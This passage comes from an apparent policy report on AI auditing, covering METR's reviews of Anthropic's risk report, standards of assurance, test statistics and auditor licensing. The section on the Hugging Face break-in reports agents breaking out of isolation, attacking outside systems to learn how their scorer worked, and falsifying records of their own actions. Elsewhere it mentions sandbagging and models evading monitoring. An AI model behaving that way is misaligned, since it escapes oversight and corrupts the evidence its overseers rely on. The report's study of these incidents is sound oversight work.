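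Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for the "low" rating through a chain of claims. Some are about ability, namely that the models probably could not do much serious harm undetected. Others are about the models' inclinations, based on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Most of the rest are about safeguards, such as software that monitors what models do inside the company and would probably catch a problem in time.

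Three people examined this argument for METR and describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material left out of the public version. They did not test the models or inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. After hearing its comments, the reviewers changed some wording but no conclusions.

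Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to how Anthropic had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

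The reviewers agreed with the rating but not with most of the reasoning behind it, a difference that a one-word verdict of "agree" would not have shown. The difference matters because limited ability offers less protection as models improve. If a later model could act undetected, the case for low risk would have to rest on training and monitoring, the parts the reviewers found weak.

After seeing examples that appeared only in the internal report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a member of the public who read all 186 pages carefully would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of how models evade monitoring could help someone build a model that does it better. An outside reader with access is useful because they can at least report whether the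 withheld evidence makes the monitoring look stronger or weaker.

METR's reviews seem to have had some effect on Anthropic. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Gathering evidence for METR also happened to expose a gap in that evidence before METR had reached any finding. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

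In October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic announced the arrangement five days before the misalignment review came out, so the review did not cause it.

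The first results of closer access appeared in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time the risk from models speeding up AI research. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in its report that they had not, though with less confidence than before.

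Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The earlier "lightweight" review had no redactions. Better access gave METR firmer grounds for its conclusions, but the public had to take more of them on trust.

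People disagree about how far the public should trust METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR's blunt criticism in the October review is some evidence against the suspicion that it would go easy on Anthropic. But Anthropic could lawfully have stopped the review from being published, so the review does not answer the point about authority.

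### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of its models' hacking skills, using thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR to investigate while its own investigation was still running. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

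#### The mandate and the access

The seven agreed questions asked:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI intended them for release
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how that changed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed

OpenAI requested the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using similar message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the mandate covered neither. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigators could therefore explain what happened over a few days without saying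 whether OpenAI had been careless or whether it would happen again.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they gave little evidence of what the other agents were doing. After the investigators raised this in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided almost 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some transcripts the investigators already had. They also received the board's contents and spoke to nine researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

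They also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts still had small pieces missing.

#### The findings

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

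The test itself helped cause the attack on Hugging Face. According to the test's designers, 30–40% of the tasks may be impossible to solve in the permitted way, which they had not intended. Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they found out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without the attack.

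Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, partly because they generally tended to help their peers. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, though they could not rule out subtler ones. The systems under investigation had therefore tried to edit the evidence, which auditors usually worry that a company will do.

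#### The $400,000 in credits

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over six days, to analyse transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word-fragments each. That is about $22,000 per day for each of the three investigators. The free use alone was worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at their lowest assurance level to cost.

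California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* points out that the model doing the analysis came from the same family as those in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5% of the attackers were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case an agent had given a malicious change an innocent-looking description, and the assistant's summary did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

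They had little choice, because three people could not have read the material in six days or even six months. A second company's model would have been a useful check on the first, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts.

OpenAI is unlikely to have used the credits to buy a favourable report, because the findings are embarrassing to it. The investigators' own account of their incentives is better evidence of influence. They write that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in their private report, and removed some context about how the main model was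 trained and used.

#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI shut down the main model and restricted access to it. It also slowed its development of new frontier models while strengthening its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). These steps followed the incident, and it is hard to say whether the outside investigation added to them. The Decoder reported that METR had meanwhile proposed that companies log all such incidents and submit the worst to independent investigation. In September California adopted two laws on AI auditing, and MLex (2026) describes the run of incidents with AI agents as part of the background to these laws.

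### Comparing the four

The Hugging Face investigation is the clearest case of a finding that an audit of one system could not have produced, because testing a single copy of the model would not have shown 1,200 copies organising themselves. To explain the attack, the investigators had to combine evidence from the agents' reasoning, the messages between them, the faulty test and the shared software that connected them.

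The review of Anthropic's report also depended on examining the company, not just the model. The evidence on whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model was in examples that only insiders had seen. The European audits can show that a platform ignores users' complaints or keeps a poor archive of advertisements, which no test of its recommendation algorithm would reveal.

PwC could examine Facebook's whole privacy programme, had two years for each report and worked under a federal order, but it still missed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It judged Facebook by the company's own list of controls. The platforms' auditors face a milder version of this problem when they accept a company's benchmarks.

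The two METR records have a different weakness. Their scope was broad in kind, but the company could limit it. OpenAI kept its safeguards and remedies out of the investigation, though a regulator would most want to know about these. Anthropic let METR judge its safeguards, but only from Anthropic's description of them. Both companies also decided what the public could read.

A wide scope is most useful when the auditor can check the company's account against other evidence. Tracing 100 random messages back to their authors took little work compared with the rest of the Hugging Face investigation, and it helped readers judge how much the investigators might have missed. PwC could have done something similar by choosing a few dozen apps at random and following the data each one collected. The sample would probably not have included Kogan's quiz, but PwC might well have noticed that Facebook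 had no reliable way to find out where the data went.

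## Standards of practice: criteria, evidence and levels of assurance

A standard of practice is a set of shared rules for how auditors plan their work, judge evidence and word their findings. With a good standard, two competent auditors who examined the same company would do comparable work, and readers would know what their conclusions meant. In the EU, platform auditors must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", a phrase that has an agreed meaning among accountants. METR's reviewers called their work on Anthropic's report "relatively lightweight", which has no agreed meaning, so readers have to study METR's methods to know how far to rely on its conclusions.

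### What a standard of practice settles

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the auditee agree on its scope and criteria, what the auditor can access, and what the auditor may publish. A standard can fix some of these terms so that the auditee can't bargain over them, or require the auditor to report any restriction prominently.

Accountants require evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. All 10,000 of a lender's loan files would be sufficient for most purposes, but not appropriate if the lender had edited them first.

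An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Many financial auditors start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company that earned $10 million they would start by treating a misstatement above $500,000 as material. A much smaller misstatement can still be material if it hides a bribe. Similarly, if 12 random files are missing from the lender's 10,000, the approval rates will barely change. But if those 12 are the only files in which a loan officer explained why he overruled the model, their absence is material. There is no convention like the 5% figure for changes to AI systems, and Brundage and colleagues note that the field has not agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit.

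A standard also sets out how to handle disagreements. It might give the auditee the right to correct factual errors and print its objections beside the finding, but not to change the conclusion. Auditors may also disagree among themselves, and American rules for financial audits require the team to record in its files any disagreements about important conclusions and how it resolved them.

Finally, a standard specifies how auditors word their conclusions. Financial auditors choose from four opinions. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects, and a qualified one means they are fair except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means they are misleading as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor explains why they could not form an opinion. AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, so two auditors can both report that a system "passed" and mean different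 things.

### Standards for the system, the company and the auditor

People often speak of "AI standards" without saying who or what has to meet them. A standard for a system might require a credit model to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8. A standard for a company might require the lender to name someone who can switch the model off, and ISO/IEC 42001 is of this kind. A standard for auditors might require them to disclose who paid them and how they chose their sample. (ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.)

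Meeting one of these is little evidence of meeting the others. An auditor can follow every professional rule and report that the lender's model is terrible. If the lender then advertises that its audit "followed international standards", the claim will be true of how the auditor worked, but it does not mean that the model performed well.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low. The auditor then gives a positive conclusion, stating that in their opinion the company complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit. The auditor then gives a negative conclusion, stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed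 to comply.

At the lender, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the head of lending, compare approval rates month by month and follow up anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also draw a sample of files, recalculate the results and check the files against records from outside the lending department. The two conclusions can sound similar to a layperson, but a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention offers little reassurance if the auditor checked very little.

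Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels and take the name of the lowest, "limited assurance", from accounting. In their sample conclusion for that level, auditors who queried a system for three weeks report finding no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The researchers acknowledge that some other fields would not count such a brief engagement as an audit. At the next level, auditors might state positively that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The term for the highest level, "very high assurance", has no settled meaning in auditing, so Brundage and colleagues drew on the verification of arms-control treaties to define it.

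Neither of the accountants' levels of assurance corresponds to a percentage. An auditor may use a statistical test with 95% confidence as part of the evidence, but reasonable assurance is a judgement about all the evidence, including whether the data are genuine.

### An assurance audit, step by step

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapted these accounting practices to AI. They worked for BABL AI, a company that sells audits under New York City's Local Law 144, so they had both practical experience and a commercial interest in the idea. In their design, which they call a criterion audit, an independent outsider judges whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other set of rules. The auditor first breaks these requirements into criteria for which evidence can clearly show whether the system meets them. Lam and colleagues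 cite ISAE 3000, an international standard for non-financial assurance, under which suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

The audit has five steps:

1. In scoping, the auditor learns how the system works and which of the company's processes matter under the law, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents as evidence for each criterion. The auditor can ask for more, and forms a provisional opinion.
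3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by reading original message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome, the level of assurance, and what was in and out of scope. The company may first check the report, but only for factual errors and serious omissions.
5. The auditor issues a certificate stating whether the system passed or failed.

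Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for Local Law 144 audits. Eight cover the impact ratios and the choices behind them, such as whether "selected" means getting an interview or getting the job. Three require the company to have someone accountable for the risk of bias, who has defined duties and carries them out. The last three require an assessment of the tool's risks. The last two groups aren't in the law, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't trust the ratios without them. For example, if the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor needs to ask whether the ratios reflect who appears on that page.

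These criteria would have caught some of the problems in New York's published audits, such as unexplained data. However, none of the 14 sets a minimum impact ratio, because the law has none. A tool with a ratio of 0.33 could apparently pass if the company had calculated, disclosed and assessed the ratio properly. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that if the law is too narrow, auditors may end up working through a checklist that doesn't serve its purpose.

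Lam and colleagues' choice of method is more debatable. They considered having auditors test the system, but preferred to have the company run the tests and the auditor verify them. This is cheaper for a company with hundreds of algorithms, and auditors don't have to judge their own tests. But it has the same weakness as PwC's assessments of Facebook, which started from the company's own account. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping. A standard could combine the two methods by making the auditor repeat a random sample of the company's tests.

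### How many clean tests are enough

Some questions of sufficiency have a numerical answer. Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests on a chatbot and sees no failures. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If an auditor runs *n* independent tests and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small failure rate *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support the same claim by more than half.

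| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

If people use the chatbot 10 million times a month, a bound of 0.1% allows up to 10,000 failures a month. That might be tolerable for wrong opening hours but not for bad advice on suicide. The formula doesn't determine what failure rate is material, so someone has to decide that before the auditor can choose *n*.

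The auditor also has to choose the number of tests, *n*, in advance and report every test. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 tests has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A company that ran 14 batches would have about an even chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to show the auditor.

The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, and the model treats every rewording alike, the auditor has only 100 independent results, so the bound is about 3%.

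Large numbers of tests take too long to mark by hand. An expert who spent five minutes on each of 300,000 answers would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore automate the marking, often with another language model, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains. If the automated marker misses half of all failures, 3,000 tests in which it finds no failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

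Even if every test is marked correctly, the bound holds only for use that resembles the tests. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are in a language the auditor never tried, and that the chatbot fails in a fifth of them. These conversations alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.2%, twice the supposed maximum. Running another million tests in English would not reveal these failures. The auditor could draw the tests at random from real conversations, but the sample would contain few examples of rare attacks and none of uses that haven't begun.

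The system must also behave the same way in tests as in real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. An AI model may similarly hide an ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model can recognise the auditor's tests, 3,000 clean results show only how it behaves under test. More tests of the same kind don't solve this, so the auditor needs tests that the model can't tell from real use, or evidence from inside the model. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to start looking for sandbagging at their second level of assurance.

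An audit result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. After even a small change, such as a new rule that sends some users' questions to a different model, the auditor must repeat the tests or explain why the earlier results still apply. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

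A careful auditor would write something like "In 3,000 tests drawn at random from May's customer enquiries, version 4.2 gave no unlawful advice. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on such enquiries was below 0.1%." This is less impressive than "independently proven safe", but it specifies the version, the month and the type of enquiry, so a reader can tell when it stops applying.

### What exists at the end of 2026

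Many organisations have published documents that are called standards, frameworks or best practice, but very few of these set criteria that a company could fail in an audit.

The best-known American guidance on AI risk is NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An auditor can use it to organise an examination and identify what is missing. But it sets no limit on acceptable risk, so an auditor couldn't fail a company on it unless a contract, a law or the company's own policy committed the company to part of it.

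NIST is also revising the framework. According to a notice on the online edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Anyone who reports an audit against the framework will have to say which version they used.

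The EU's standards come closer to a test that a company could fail. The AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these through a joint committee called JTC 21. A company that follows a harmonised standard can get a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it complies with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

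The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, requirements in the Act that existing international work did not cover, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an "exceptional and temporary" measure, the two bodies would skip the formal vote on any draft that got a positive result in the consultation and leave any comments for the next version.

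CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, one of the main standards, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The same database lists it as in force from 14 October. If a company claims to follow EN 18286, an auditor could fail it for how it manages quality, but that would not show whether a particular hiring tool discriminates. Nor would it prove a breach of the EU AI Act, because companies may comply by other means. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes the standards as something companies "can" use.

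The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what its members, the companies that build the most capable models, do or have considered. An auditor could not fail a company on it, because it covers practices "rather than prescribed standards" and expressly leaves out auditing and checks of legal compliance. It is still a useful guide to evidence. It describes how outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find scoring errors or discover that small changes to a prompt alter the result. It also lists reasoning mistakes that reviewers should look for, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none.

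Other documents concern the people doing the testing. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) advises third-party evaluators on automated tests of language models. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which nine countries and the EU belong. The UK AI Security Institute expects agreed practices of this kind to make evaluations easier to compare. A reader could use the guidance to criticise an evaluator's work, but not to fail the developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard drafted in consultation with 23 experts, covers how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer could use it to find a developer's report inadequate, but a complete report might well describe a dangerous model.

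The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is the closest evaluators have come to setting a minimum standard. An evaluator could use it to say publicly that a company gives outsiders too little access. A company that met all the letter's conditions would have shown only that it gave evaluators access.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation to turn general AI standards into criteria that an assessor can test. Appia's members include Google, Microsoft and Mastercard, and OpenAI helped found it. The members still had to write the criteria, which could eventually let an auditor fail a model or product.

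### Whether to set standards now

The Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professionals who follow set standards covering a system's data, model and deployment. In their hypothetical example, an insurer overcharges some districts because its data date from when many young drivers lived there. An auditor whose standard covered only the model could easily miss the outdated data.

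However, the methods are still immature. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking a question as a user would. A standard written then might have had auditors grading answers while companies were selling agents that act on their own. Government evaluators have not settled the basics either. The UK AI Security Institute lists open questions from a meeting of evaluators, such as which measures to prioritise and how flexible report templates should be. Participants also noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. A standard based on immature methods can fail in the same way as the one for DNA software, which laboratories could meet without learning when their results became unreliable.

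Companies also help write the rules they will have to follow. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions the company's part in the international standards committee on AI, NIST's AI consortium and several industry bodies. Nemko Digital, a member of Appia, writes that members draft the specifications and that joining early is a chance to shape the criteria. In Europe, questions to the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency and the range of experts on JTC 21 were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman. None of this proves that any particular standard is weak. Companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and a committee without them might set impossible tests. But companies have an interest in criteria they already meet, and Lam and colleagues think the worry about corporate capture is warranted.

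A broader committee offers some protection against capture but tends to be slow. JTC 21 was broad and late, and CEN and CENELEC then made up time by dropping a vote. Manheim, Martin and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards as the technology changes. This would reduce the risk of entrenching bad methods, though companies could try to capture the board as well.

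Rules for auditors' conduct are a better place to start than rules for AI systems, because accountants and statisticians have already worked out much of what is needed. Whatever tests they use, auditors could disclose who paid them, what they were unable to see, how many tests they ran and how many failed. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of user it represents, since a test that imitates ordinary users reveals little about how a system responds to malicious ones. Pass marks and test methods could expire after a year or two, so that someone has to justify them again.

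Disclosure rules alone would repeat the main weakness of New York's hiring law, under which a company can publish a very bad result and still comply. Regulators can set thresholds in some fields before the science matures in others. American agencies have used the four-fifths rule in hiring for decades, and a regulator could adopt it now as the point at which an employer must justify its tool. There is no comparable rule of thumb for how often a model may help someone plan a cyberattack.

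## Training, certification and registration of auditors

In most places anyone can set up as an AI auditor, and even a good standard of practice is of little use to an auditor who can't tell a sound test from a poor one. Financial auditing guards against such incompetence by requiring the accountant who signs off a public company's accounts to have passed professional exams and to work for a firm that a regulator inspects. The accountant can also lose their licence for bad work.

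AI auditing has the beginnings of a similar system. A person can earn a certificate, usually by passing an exam. A firm can get accreditation, which officially confirms that it is competent to audit or certify others. A government can require auditors to register on an official list, with or without a test of competence. Because these checks are separate, a registered auditor may never have taken an exam, and a certified auditor may work for a firm that has not been accredited.

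### Credentials for individuals

Technology-ethics specialists founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in late 2023 to turn AI auditing into a profession. Matsakis (2023), in *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*, reported plans for a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certificate. The founders told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that they might also investigate members who broke the new association's standards. Three years later there is no sign of the certificate, although the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)*, describes the association as the "only global professional body" for such auditors. Two of its leading members run Eticas and BABL AI, which sell bias audits, so they know the work well but also have an interest in who counts as qualified.

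ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate in 2025 for people who already know how to audit. CFOtech reported that candidates at first needed one of three established auditing or accounting qualifications. ISACA now accepts more than a dozen, mostly if the holder works in IT audit or advice. ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* sets out a syllabus covering AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Training Camp's *What Is AAIA* (2026), a guide from a company that sells exam preparation, describes an exam of 90 questions in two and a half hours, with a fee of $599 for non-members. Nearly half the exam concerns AI operations. Holders must follow a code of ethics and complete ten hours of AI training a year, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*.

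The engineers' association IEEE checks applicants' work experience, then requires a course and an exam. Its certificate, called CertifAIEd, lasts three years. IEEE also certifies products under that name, so customers need to ask whether it refers to a product or an employee.

ForHumanity has much lower barriers. According to its announcement of a Canadian branch, anyone can take its free training and then an exam. *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems* describes the course that all ForHumanity's certified auditors must take, which teaches the organisation's own terms, roles and audit manuals. They then study a particular set of ForHumanity's criteria, such as those for data-protection law or for hiring tools in New York City. The certificate is therefore evidence that someone knows ForHumanity's method, which may differ from the one a client or regulator wants.

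BABL AI also trains auditors. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses, on machine learning, impact assessment, governance, the statistics of testing, and auditing. To earn the full professional certificate, rather than proof of having finished the courses, students must also complete a project, pass an exam and accept a code of conduct.

Reliable counts of credential holders are hard to find, and the holders are hard to compare. An ISACA candidate has usually audited something before but may know little about machine learning, while a ForHumanity candidate may know machine learning but have little auditing experience. An exam can show that a candidate knows what an impact ratio is, but it is a weaker test of whether they would notice that a lender had left its loan officers out of the audit.

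### Accreditation of firms

Clients usually hire a firm, so the firm's procedures matter as much as an employee's certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds to older rules for certifying management systems of any kind. A certifying firm must be impartial, allow enough time for each audit, and send people who understand both AI and management.

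The firm can then apply to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States. Assessors read the firm's procedures, check its staff's qualifications and watch its auditors at work with a client. The assessors return regularly and can suspend the accreditation. Unaccredited firms can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a customer shown one should check who accredited the issuer. An accredited firm may employ nobody who can test a model for dangerous abilities, because certifying a management system doesn't require such tests.

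Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually the company that developed it) must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy before selling it. For some of these systems, an officially approved outside firm, called a notified body, must check this. National authorities approve these firms after examining their independence and competence, and then notify the European Commission.

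| High-risk system | Who checks it | Postponed start date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider, if it applies harmonised standards in full; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

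The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses, including biometrics, and August 2027 for regulated products. The EU has since moved to postpone both dates. The rules for approving notified bodies have applied since August 2025.

Delays to the EU's technical standards also affect who checks AI systems. A company that sells face-recognition software must use a notified body until the Commission has listed suitable standards or issued its own substitute. The notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documents. It can demand access to the model only if other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

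Most high-risk systems will never go through this process. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, noted that the AI Act would require third-party audits only "very, very rarely". In the EU, a company that sells hiring software can assess its own product, whereas an employer using the same software in New York City may need an independent audit. But the EU company must meet requirements on data, accuracy and oversight, while the New York audit only has to report some ratios.

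### California's registry of auditors

On 9 September 2026 California adopted two laws about AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 does not itself require any company to have an audit.

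Registered auditors, which may be firms or individuals, have to follow these rules:

- They must tell the agency which California laws they audit under, what certifications or accreditations they hold, which standards they apply, and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. They may black out trade secrets.
- The people assigned to an audit must together have the skills it needs, including any specialist knowledge.
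- Auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit. A firm also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit.
- The client must receive a signed report that covers the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols. The report must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in access.

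AB 1405 improves on New York's law by requiring auditors to disclose gaps in their evidence. An auditor who saw only 100 loan files, or who had to take the client's word about a repair, would have to say so in the report. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

The law does not require auditors to pass an examination. A firm could register with no certifications, as long as it did not claim to have any, and the registry must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors on it. The agency may add professional standards later, but until it does, nobody checks in advance whether auditors meet the rule on skills.

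The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation. It can remove an auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, or refer the case to the state's Attorney General. Reports may be rare, because a client with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain and the people the AI system affects will not usually have seen the audit. The auditor's employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation, are the most likely to report a violation.

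Legislators also weakened the employment rule before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, auditors can start negotiating a job with the client as soon as they have signed the report.

AB 1405 deems licensed accountants to meet the rules on independence, competence and report content if they follow their own profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. Those standards also require independence and competence. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. The board may then have to decide whether the accountant was competent to audit a chatbot, although its expertise is in accountancy.

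### Designated verifiers, and plans elsewhere

Under the other law, SB 813, the state will designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending an IVO that falls short, but it sets no date for designating the first IVO.

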